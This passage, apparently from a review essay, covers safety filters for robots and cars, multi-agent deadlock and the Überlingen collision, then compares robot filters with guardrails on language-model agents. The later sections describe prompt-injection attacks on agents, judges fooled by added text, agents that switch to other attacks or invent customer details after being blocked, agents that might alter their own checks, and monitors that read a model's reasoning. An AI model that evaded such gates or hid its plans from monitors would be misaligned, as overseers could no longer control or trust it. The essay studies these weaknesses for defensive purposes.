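By contrast, pedestrians in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) yielded more often to automated cars than to human-driven ones, possibly because they were unsure how the automated cars would react. A reinforcement-learning model generated these interactions, so they are weaker evidence than observations of real pedestrians. If uncertainty is the reason, people may yield less as they gain experience with automated cars.

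### Drivers around Waymo's cars

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from Waymo's cars on real roads to find 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of a nearby human-driven car.

| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
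| Gap under 10 metres | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowing of the car behind within 2 seconds | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

Drivers left a median gap about 2 metres shorter ahead of a Waymo, and the difference remained when the researchers compared cars travelling at similar speeds. Some drivers may have been exploiting the Waymo's caution, while others may have learned that it brakes reliably, which makes a shorter gap less risky. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot separate these explanations. They also note that Waymos keep longer following distances, which may affect where other drivers cut in.

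The larger speed difference is weaker evidence of exploitation than the researchers suggest. They interpret it as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to make room, but a car that is faster than the one behind it pulls away, so the gap grows. Very short gaps were also rarer ahead of a Waymo, which doesn't suggest that drivers were ignoring the danger. The effect on the Waymo was small too, since it typically slowed by only about 1 km/h more than a human-driven car did.

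The dataset dates from 2021, so it can't show what drivers have learned since driverless taxis became more common. More recent accounts, such as the one from the Austin driver who regularly goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs, are less systematic. One participant in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the car "keeps letting others go". Such comments show that passengers notice the caution, but not how often other drivers take advantage of it.

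An online survey suggests that drivers' cooperation with another car may depend more on its driving style than on whether it is automated. In *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic*, Zhang, Awad and colleagues (2024) asked drivers what they would do in various traffic situations. Drivers were less cooperative toward vehicles with a conservative style, especially automated ones. But only drivers who described their own style as moderate were less cooperative toward automated vehicles in general. People may act differently on the road than they say they would in a survey.

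### Making cautious cars more assertive

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra distance where other cars might cut in. But a longer gap would also make it easier for the next driver to cut in. Alhuraish and colleagues also ask whether cars should vary their behaviour slightly so that other drivers cannot rely on it. Karpus asks in the LMU Munich press release whether a self-driving car should be "less polite and more aggressive" if people won't let it join from a side road.

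Waymo gave disruption to traffic as its reason for making its cars drive more assertively, so the change is not evidence that the company had found people exploiting them.

A car can be more assertive without weakening its safety filter. At a stop sign, for example, it can set off when its turn comes and still brake if another driver goes too. This helps against drivers who give way to any car that starts moving, but not against a driver who knows the car will brake in the end.

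Sequential Chicken addresses this by always leaving some chance that the car won't yield, but a worst-case filter forbids the car from driving on when that could cause a collision. Soni and Fox discuss a milder deterrent, in which the car comes close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable without touching them. A car moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared stops in 10 centimetres, so a filter could let it come quite close to someone standing still. That might deter most people, but probably not someone deliberately testing whether the car will stop.

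## What happens when filters conflict?

A filter that keeps an agent safe from one neighbour may require it to move too close to another. This conflict can end in a violation that can no longer be prevented, or in a deadlock, where every agent is safe but none can reach its goal. Either can happen even when all the agents cooperate and all their filters work as designed.

### Safe in pairs but not together

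Suppose robots A and C drive toward each other at their top speed of 2 metres per second, in a corridor too narrow for passing. They are 5.5 metres apart, and robot B stands halfway between them. Each robot can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and any two must stay at least 1 metre apart.

Each pair could stay safe without the third robot. If A and C both brake, they stop 1.5 metres apart. If A brakes while B drives away from it, their gap never falls below 1.75 metres, and the same goes for B and C. With all three in the corridor, A and C still end up at most 1.5 metres apart, but B needs 1 metre on each side, so no combination of actions keeps all three robots far enough apart.

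Control engineers use the term "leaky corner" for a state that lies in the safe set of every pair of agents but outside the safe set of the whole group. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with simulated air taxis, which cannot fly slower than 60 knots and often have to turn to avoid one another. One aircraft flies at 110 knots, and another crosses toward its path from the front left at the same speed. The filters keep these two apart. With a third aircraft on the right, flying the opposite way at 60 knots, the aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, even though every pair starts inside its pairwise safe set and all three try to avoid one another.

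Choi and colleagues conclude that the first aircraft started in a leaky corner. The simulation alone shows only that these filters failed, since another combination of turns might have worked. Settling the question would require solving the safety problem for all three aircraft at once, which has too many variables for exact methods.

### Allowing only one close neighbour

Choi and colleagues therefore derive a condition that needs only pairwise calculations. For agent i and neighbour j, let V(i, j) be the smallest distance they will ever have if both do their best to stay apart. Let V_worst(i, j) be the smallest distance if j does its worst. With a minimum distance r, agent i can stay clear of all its neighbours if

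V(i, j) ≥ r for every neighbour j, and V_worst(i, j) < r for at most one of them

When V_worst is below r, agent i needs that neighbour's cooperation to stay safe. The condition allows one such neighbour. Agent i can coordinate with it without considering the others, because each of them is far enough away to keep its distance by its own actions, whatever agent i does.

In the corridor, the condition fails for B. If B accelerated away from A at its maximum rate and A kept its speed, the gap would shrink to 0.75 metres. The same is true of C, so B needs both neighbours to cooperate.

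The condition protects only agent i. Two of its neighbours may still get in each other's way, a problem Choi and colleagues leave open because the number of combinations to analyse grows so quickly. The proof also assumes that the more distant neighbours stay away. If one of them becomes a second close neighbour, agent i may be unable to retreat from it while avoiding the first.

For training, the researchers turn the condition into a distance beyond which no single neighbour can force a violation. This distance is 1 metre for drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, and 4,600 feet for air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart. The policy receives a penalty when two or more neighbours are within this distance and approaching, but not when only one is. To keep the policy from becoming too cautious, the researchers leave the filter off for the first half of training, then gradually increase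 the required separation from zero.

### Dealing with the most urgent pair first

Training makes crowded encounters rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so the filter still needs a rule for them. Each agent calculates V(i, j) − r for every neighbour it can observe, and its filter enforces only the constraint for the neighbour with the smallest value. Both agents in a pair solve the same CBF quadratic program for their two actions, and each carries out its own part, so each must know the other's nominal action.

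Enforcing one constraint at a time avoids conflicts in which no action satisfies every constraint, but it temporarily leaves the other neighbours unprotected. Two agents may also disagree about which pair is most urgent. If A gives priority to B while B gives priority to C, A counts on a correction that B is not making. Jankovic and Santillo's simulation showed this danger when two robots hit a third that could not make its share of the correction.

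A hostile agent could also exploit the rule by flying straight at another aircraft. It would become that aircraft's most urgent neighbour, and the aircraft's filter would stop guarding against all the others. This is an inference from how the rule works, not an experimental result.

Choi and colleagues tested their complete method, which combines the training penalty with the filter, in simulations with four and eight drones. They compared it with an exponential CBF, a hand-designed filter, and with the learned graph method that Zhang, So and colleagues introduced in 2025. All training used four drones. The table shows the share of recorded data in which drones were too close together.

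| Method | Too close, 4 drones | Too close, 8 drones | Reached goal, 8 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned graph method | 0.04% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Exponential CBF | 0% | 8.8% | 93% |
| Choi and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the new method uses a model of how the drones move and the learned graph method does not. In a hardware test, three small drones had to fly through two shared waypoints. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the new policy and 25.29 seconds with one trained without the filter. With that policy, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using, so the drone had to come back for a second attempt.

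The air taxis were a harder test because they can't stop. The researchers simulated peak traffic around San Francisco Bay, with eight aircraft merging into one corridor or sixteen in two crossing corridors. They ran 25 simulations for each method.

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
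| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method shortened journeys by about a third in both scenarios. It more than halved the time aircraft spent too close together when merging, but barely changed it at the crossing. Training with the filter alone more than doubled the time spent too close together at the crossing. No method eliminated these violations, which is consistent with a guarantee that covers only pairs of aircraft.

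### How two robots block each other

Even two robots can deadlock. In the earlier CBF example, A and B approach head-on from 3 metres apart, and each uses its half of the allowance. After five seconds they are within 2 centimetres of the minimum gap and moving at less than 1 centimetre per second. If each robot's goal lies behind the other, neither will reach it.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, explain this as a balance of forces. For a robot at position p with neighbours at positions p_j, the solution of the quadratic program has the form

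u = u_nom + ½ Σ μ_j (p − p_j)

The nominal action u_nom pulls the robot toward its goal, and each term in the sum pushes it directly away from a neighbour. The multiplier μ_j is zero unless the constraint for neighbour j is active, meaning the robot is using its whole allowance there. In a deadlock, the pull and the pushes cancel. For example, if A's nominal speed is 1.5 metres per second and B is 1 metre straight ahead, μ settles at 3 and the push is also 1.5 metres per second.

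The robots do not go around each other, even with free space on both sides, because the pull toward the goal and the push from the safety filter act along the same line and neither has a sideways component. Grover and colleagues prove that two deadlocked robots are always exactly the minimum distance apart, on the edge of the safe set, so the constraint that prevents a collision also keeps them stuck.

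*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) proves that robots meeting head-on under this filter get stuck however strongly each controller pulls toward its goal. The filter slows the robot with the stronger pull first. The other continues at its nominal speed until its own constraint becomes active, and then both stop.

In open space, two robots get stuck only if they and their goals are exactly in line, so a small random push can free them. But they may get stuck again, and a push may not help if they are blocked at a doorway too narrow for both. Larger groups can block one another in more ways. The researchers counted one possible blocking arrangement for two robots, four for three and 18 for four.

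Real wheeled robots were hard to align exactly, so the 2019 experiments started from positions that the researchers treated as a deadlock. In a later demonstration, three robots did get stuck, and someone had to free them by hand.

### Getting out of a deadlock

One solution is for the robots to circle each other. In the 2019 method, each robot checks whether it has almost stopped, its filter permits almost no movement and its goal is still some distance away. If so, the robots rotate around their common centre, staying exactly the minimum distance apart, until they have swapped places. After that, their nominal controllers take them to their goals without bringing them closer together. Grover and colleagues prove this for two and three robots and leave larger groups to future work.

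Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, start the detour before the robots stop. Each robot calculates a risk score R from its distance to the others and how fast they are approaching, and converts it into a weight between 0 and 1:

ζ = 1 / (1 + e^(−t(R − c)))

Here c sets the level of risk at which the detour takes effect, and t sets how abruptly. When ζ is near 0, the robot heads for its real goal. As ζ approaches 1, it increasingly heads for a goal that the controller has rotated to one side, so the pull toward the goal no longer lines up with the push from a neighbour.

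In a simulation with four robots swapping places, the plain filter left them stuck in the middle. The adaptive method got all four to their goals, and sooner than an older method that keeps the detour on throughout. The adaptive method also got teams of up to 12 simulated robots closer to their goals in a fixed time. Four real robots swapped places around an obstacle. The proof does not cover robots that start exactly in line with a neighbour and their goals. For that case, the paper suggests stopping the robot while its rotated goal starts to turn.

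Robots can also keep to their paths and change only their speeds. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, consider two robots of length l, each at distance d from a doorway. The one that goes first must travel d + l before the other has travelled d, so it must be faster by a factor of at least

1 + l/d

When the robots are one length from the doorway, the factor is 2. They make the smallest joint change of speed that makes one twice as fast as the other, and whichever is already slightly faster goes first. If their speeds are 1.1 and 0.9 metres per second, they change to 1.24 and 0.62. If the faster robot slows to less than the other's speed before they reach the doorway, the order reverses.

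*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) combines this rule with a CBF that uses raw distance measurements from sensors. In simulations of two drones at a doorway and at an intersection, both drones reached their goals in all 50 runs of each scenario. None of the five alternatives succeeded in any run.

This result shows less about deadlock than it seems to, because most of the alternatives failed by colliding. Only one deadlocked, which it did in all 50 runs at the intersection. Without the speed rule, even the researchers' own CBF led to a collision every time. A working filter would have turned those collisions into deadlocks, so the speed rule was making up for a weakness in the filter. Both scenarios also used only two drones, which started at equal distances from the meeting point.

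### What an impatient agent could gain

Under the plain filter, an impatient robot gains nothing because both robots stop. The rule in Chandra and colleagues lets the faster robot go first, so an impatient robot could gain an advantage. This is an inference from the rule, not an experimental result.

Suppose both robots are 1 metre long and 1 metre from the doorway. If they approach at 1.1 and 0.9 metres per second, the faster one is through after 1.6 seconds and the slower one after 3.2. If the slower robot briefly accelerates to 1.2 just before the rule applies, it goes first instead. Once the rule applies, it moves at 1.4 and the other robot at 0.7, so it gets through after 1.4 seconds and saves 1.8. The other robot loses about 1.2 seconds. A learning algorithm that rewards short journeys would probably discover this without needing to understand the rule.

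If both robots learn, each has a reason to approach slightly faster than the other, until both arrive at top speed. They then have less room to stop if anything goes wrong. A robot that always waits will go second whenever it meets one that has learned to approach fast.

People could gain even more because Chandra and colleagues do not expect them to adjust their speed by the required amount, so the robot makes the whole change. If a person walks at 1.2 metres per second and the robot is driving at 1.1, the robot slows to 0.6. A commuter who meets the same robot every day needs only to walk slightly faster than the robot to make it slow down. If the commuter slows below the robot's speed, the robot speeds up instead and the commuter loses the advantage.

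When two robots have exactly the same speed, Chandra and colleagues decide the order with an auction. The highest bidder goes first and pays for the delay it causes the others. Suppose going first is worth 5 to A and 3 to B. If both bid honestly, A goes first and pays 3. If B bids 6, it goes first but pays 5 for something worth 3, which leaves it worse off than bidding honestly.

The auction would do little to stop the race for speed, since it applies only to exact ties. The payments also have to be in something the robots' owners value. Because the robots cannot see one another's bids, the paper calculates payments from randomly generated bids, which weakens the incentive to bid honestly if the random bids differ from the real ones.

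### The Überlingen collision

Conflicts can also arise when two safety systems direct the same agents. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU.

Both aircraft carried the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). Like a safety filter, it acts when a collision is close, but it relies on the pilots to carry out its instructions. The two systems coordinate so one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. According to SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, the TCAS instructions came at about the same time as an air traffic controller's instruction to one of the crews.

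TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb, and the controller told them to descend. One crew member pointed out that the system said "climb", and another replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The Tupolev's crew descended, and so did the Boeing's crew, who were following TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.

Either plan could have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The TCAS instructions worked like a contract, in which each aircraft's safety depended on the other doing its part. The controller's plan depended on the Boeing staying at its altitude. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller.

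The rules did not clearly establish which plan had priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international regulations ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. The design of TCAS itself was clear. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, wrote that it provides "only one procedure" after a TCAS instruction, which is to follow it, even if this means departing from a controller's instruction.

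International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Engineers also changed the onboard logic. The version in use in 2002 could reverse its instructions in some situations, but did not at Überlingen. A later version, 7.1, monitors whether each aircraft is following its instruction. If one moves the wrong way, the system can reverse the other's instruction so that they separate. In a case like Überlingen, it could tell the Boeing's crew to climb.

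The new logic no longer needs both crews to comply from the start, but it still needs enough time for the reversal to work. A crew that ignored its instruction and then changed its mind at the last moment could still undo the correction. Choi and colleagues point out that such systems also assume no more than two aircraft are involved in a conflict. Air traffic control normally ensures this, but it would be harder to guarantee in dense air-taxi traffic.

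### What each remedy assumes of the other agents

| Remedy | Assumption about the others | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent pair first | The neighbour gives priority to the same pair | The agent makes only part of the necessary correction |
| Priority between agents | Everyone uses the same ranking, and the lower-ranked agent yields | Both go, or both wait |
| Rotation | All the stuck robots circle together in the same direction | They stay stuck or get in one another's way |
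| Slack in the goal constraint | Nothing beyond what the safety filter already assumes | Not applicable |
| Slack in the safety constraint | The others leave enough room to make up for the shortfall | The agents come too close |
| Communication | Messages are true and arrive in time | The agent acts on wrong information |
| Joint computation | Everyone reports its nominal action and carries out the result | The combined actions may be unsafe |

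Slack is how far an optimiser may violate a constraint, in exchange for a penalty. Zhang and colleagues allow slack only in the constraint that moves a robot toward its goal, so a conflict delays the robot but does not weaken the filter. Slack in the safety constraint would let the filter return an action even in a leaky corner, but the agents would then come closer than the minimum distance.

The corridor example shows why the choice of remedy still matters when a violation is unavoidable. A and C stop 1.5 metres apart with B between them. If B gives A fixed priority, it keeps 1 metre from A but ends up 0.5 metres from C. If slack spreads the violation equally, B has 0.75 metres on each side. If these distances are between the robots' centres and each robot is 0.6 metres long, B hits C under fixed priority but touches neither robot with slack.

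Communication and joint computation can help only before robots enter a leaky corner, because once they are in it, no safe combination of actions is left. Used earlier, they can show that a group is heading for one while each pair still looks safe. If B had told A and C a second earlier that it was in the corridor, each could have stopped 2.75 metres from it.

Joint computation also gives agents a reason to misreport what they want. In the earlier example, the central program reduced nominal speeds of 2 metres per second for A and 0.5 for B to 1.75 and 0.25. If A reports a nominal speed of 2.5 instead, it drives at the 2 metres per second it wanted, and B has to stop. The combined speed is the same, so A has exploited the program without breaking its safety guarantee.

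## Can a language-model agent's guardrail work like a robot's safety filter?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step. The step is often a tool call, an instruction to other software to send an email, move money or edit a file. A guardrail is a runtime check on the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. A guardrail that checks each tool call before it runs does the same job as a robot's safety filter, because it allows, blocks or replaces each action the agent proposes.

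How well the robot's guarantee carries over to a language-model agent depends on the rule. It carries over almost perfectly for a spending cap but badly for a ban on revealing private data, because no formula can determine whether an email reveals any.

### Matching the parts

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model agents in the terms of control theory. In one of its tests, a shopping agent must keep the cart within a $50 budget. The table compares this agent with a robot driving toward a wall.

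| Part | Robot near a wall | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Cart, budget and steps left before checkout |
| Action | Braking or accelerating | Text, such as an instruction to remove an item |
| Dynamics | The laws of motion | How the shop's website responds |
| Safe set | States from which the robot can still stop | Carts that the agent can still bring within budget |
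| Fallback | Full braking | Removing the most expensive items |

The agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart holds items costing $30, $30, $25, $25, $20, $16, $16 and $16, a total of $178. Removing the five most expensive leaves $48, so the cart is in the safe set. If the agent removes a $16 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $52. A check of only the next step would allow this mistake, because removing the item lowers the total. The robot has the same problem if it starts braking too late.

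The agent sees the shop only through text, so the guardrail works with a representation z of recent observations and actions. The value of z satisfies

V(z) = max_a min{ ℓ(s′), average of V(z′) }

Here a is the agent's action, and s′ and z′ are the next state and its representation. The margin ℓ is negative in failure states, and in the shop it is the budget minus the cart total. The equation resembles the Isaacs equation used in worst-case filters, but it averages over what might happen next instead of assuming the worst, so it gives no guarantee against a website or another agent that deliberately works against the user.

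The analogy is much weaker for private data. Nothing measures how close an email is to a disclosure, so the guardrail can't calculate a safety margin. A control barrier function also relies on the robot approaching the edge of the safe set gradually, whereas a single email can reveal everything at once. Whether the email does harm depends on what the recipient already knows and does next, and engineers have no reliable model of either.

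### Recovering instead of refusing

Most guardrails classify text and refuse whatever they flag. Refusing is a safe fallback when an agent is making a payment, because the user can still send the money later, but not when it is steering a car toward an obstacle.

Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a guardrail called ReGuard that also supplies a safe action. It is a small language model with one billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The training signal comes from what happens in the simulation, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and not from whether the text looks dangerous.

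ReGuard learns an estimate Q(z, a) of the smallest margin that will follow if the agent takes action a and the guardrail then acts as safely as it can. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard's recovery policy replaces it with an action that has a high Q. The policy combines Q with an ordinary language model's scores to keep the replacement text readable. ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's internal parameters, so the same guardrail can protect different agents.

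In the main test, a language model read descriptions of a simulated road and chose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. The researchers first let each guardrail steer all the time.

| What steered the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knew the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

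The comparison favours ReGuard because it had been trained on this task, while the general-purpose models had only instructions. ReGuard's monitor also performed worse than its driving. The monitor almost never rejected a safe action, but it flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's recovery policy would fail. A robot's filter with this error rate would permit many actions that lead to a crash.

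As a filter that stepped in only when it predicted a failure, ReGuard raised the success rate of all three agents tested. The researchers compared it with LlamaGuard, a classifier that can only refuse, which they had retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused, and a real car would have kept moving. Adding a separate recovery policy helped little. LlamaGuard checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often intervened too late.

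In the shopping test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget. The small model from which the researchers built ReGuard kept five within budget, but eight carts are too few to show much of a difference.

In the last test, which is closer to how people use assistants, a language model played a driver and ReGuard could only give advice. The researchers told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so its task was to persuade the driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who responded only to urgent warnings, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but ReGuard intervened in 72.4% of steps. The simulated driver did not adapt, but a person who hears warnings this often might learn to ignore them.

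ReGuard needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to harm, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for language-model agents lack one. ReGuard also learns a single safety rule in advance, so a user with different requirements would need a newly trained guardrail.

### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

Some rules need neither a simulator nor a learned monitor. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

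- **Privacy:** never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- **Daily cap:** never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
- **Revocation:** send nothing after the user withdraws access.

A gate is a guardrail that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. To enforce the daily cap, it keeps a running total for each recipient. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent someone $420 today, the gate blocks a transfer of $100 and allows one of $80. To enforce the revocation rule, it only has to store whether the user has withdrawn access.

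Blocking an action can never break either rule, so the gate always has a safe option. As with a worst-case filter, the guarantee therefore holds whatever the agent proposes or learns, and the gate doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour. But the gate needs a reliable clock, and every transfer has to pass through the gate. A software agent may also be able to alter its own checks, so the guarantee depends on keeping the gate out of the agent's control.

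Ray proves which rules a gate can enforce exactly, meaning it stops every violation and never interferes with an agent that complies. Exact enforcement requires that the gate receives correct facts, that its memory can track the rule, and that every violation happens at an identifiable step.

The rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment" fails this last condition. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but it is never definitely too late for it to come. If the gate blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but a gate has to allow or block the payment before then.

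Designers may also want to check whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a mistake in the rules could make them useless. Ray shows that no algorithm can check this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. An algorithm can check it if counters only increase and the rules compare them with fixed limits, as the daily cap and the revocation rule do.

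### When a fallible judge decides

The privacy rule needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether an email contains personal data. The judge gives each proposal a risk score, and the gate blocks those at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through (misses) but blocks more harmless actions (false blocks). Ray uses a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to calculate the lowest false-block rate that any method using the same information could achieve for each miss rate.

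A better judge can make the trade-off much less severe. Ray tested four models of different sizes from the same family on 60 tool calls, with thresholds set to miss at most 10% of violations.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 6.9% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 6.4% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 3.8% | 4% |

The smallest judge met the target only by blocking everything. Results were worse on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. With the same target, a 9-billion-parameter judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The instructions came without the surrounding conversation, and that context might have helped the judge.

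Whether an action is allowed can depend on its context. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted data the agent had read in the other. A judge given only the call cannot tell the two cases apart. When given the context as well, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised case higher in 116 pairs, but the 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest.

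Ray sets the thresholds with conformal prediction, the method that robots use to turn past prediction errors into safety margins. The designer collects n known violations and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. For an acceptable risk δ over an episode of H actions, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)δ / H, rounded down

With 17 known violations, a 5% risk and a single action, (n + 1)δ is 0.9, so k is zero and the gate has to block everything. To allow anything, it needs at least 19 examples for a single action and 999 for an episode of 50 actions. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing the risk by the number of actions, H, but requires many recorded episodes that resemble future ones.

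Long episodes are demanding because misses add up. If a judge misses a share β of violating proposals, the chance of at least one miss in H independent attempts is

1 − (1 − β)^H

If the judge misses 2% of violations and all 50 of an agent's proposals are violations, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. If only one proposal in ten is a violation, the chance is about 10%. To keep it at 5% when every proposal is a violation, the judge could miss only about one in a thousand.

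Real attempts are not independent, because a judge may treat similar proposals alike and an agent may change its proposals after a rejection. The formula still shows why a miss matters more here than for many robots. Gadipudi and colleagues' bound for robots keeps small errors from building up, because a robot that drifts toward the edge of the safe set can still move back. A language-model agent cannot take back an email that someone has already read.

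The calibration also fails if someone changes what the judge reads. When Ray added a short passage to the text without changing the underlying request, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The daily cap and revocation rule don't have this weakness, because they don't rely on the judge.

### How blocking changes the next proposal

Even an accurate measurement of a judge's errors may not predict how safe the agent will be with the gate in place. Suppose two assistants behave identically without a gate, and a judge gives their proposals identical scores. When a gate blocks an email, one assistant tells the user and stops, while the other proposes a different violation. The second assistant needs more blocking, but no test without the gate can show that. Ray proves that static scores and records of ungated behaviour are not enough in general to determine the best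 trade-off between safety and unnecessary blocking.

A gate can do better if it remembers what it has blocked. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, 40% of first proposals get a high risk score and 60% get a low one. Violations make up 80% of the high-scoring proposals and 20% of the low-scoring ones. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the agent makes a second. All second proposals get the same score, but 60% are violations when the blocked proposal scored high, and only 2% are when it scored low.

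To keep the risk of a violation at 5%, a gate that stores the first score has to block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number has to block 0.86, and a gate with a fixed threshold has to block 1.14.

Ray then tested two gates with a working agent on AgentDojo's simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Some of the data the agent read contained an attacker's instructions. The table shows results from 949 episodes for each condition.

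| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge had a lower threshold, so the results don't show that it was better. It stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the smaller judge's gate blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across all the tasks.

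Ray also reran the 389 episodes from the other three groups of tasks and compared each one with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and five succeeded only when it was on. For the other gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes diverted the agent into a different attack.

Blocking changes what an agent does next, but some of these cases may be due to chance. Without a gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second. Repeating the ungated runs several times would show how many attacks appear or disappear by chance.

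Judges that scored well on static tests did not always work well with a running agent either. The 9-billion-parameter judge was reasonably good at telling AgentDojo's harmful instructions from harmless ones. At its strictest setting, it blocked 35% of calls in the banking tasks. Task completion fell from 41% to 33%, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

### What the 94% figure measures

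In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe one study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely in most settings. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes.

The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small models on simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. An episode counted as safe only if the agent followed every procedural rule, such as checking the customer's identity before changing an order. In one version, a verifier checked each proposal against these rules, and the agent could revise any proposal that was rejected.

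| Model and task | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figures. In three of the four settings, safe completion was slightly higher with the verifier.

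The 94% is the share of violating proposals that the verifier intercepted in one setting, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. But nearly all the tasks the agent completed there still involved a violation, most often because it had made up customer details. The system accepted the agent's last proposal by default after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with any kind of verifier. So the verifier must have missed most of the violations in completed tasks, which suggests that it was less effective than the 94% implies.

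Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but the agents usually failed even without one. They completed 21.3% of tasks when they met neither a rejection nor a technical error, and 18.7% when they met a rejection but no technical error. The clearest drawback of the verifier was the extra computation, because agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text with it.

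Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating, partly because nobody has replicated it. The leading agents of late 2026 are also far stronger than both models and may respond better to a rejection.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This can reveal an unsafe plan early, but only if the model keeps writing its plans down.

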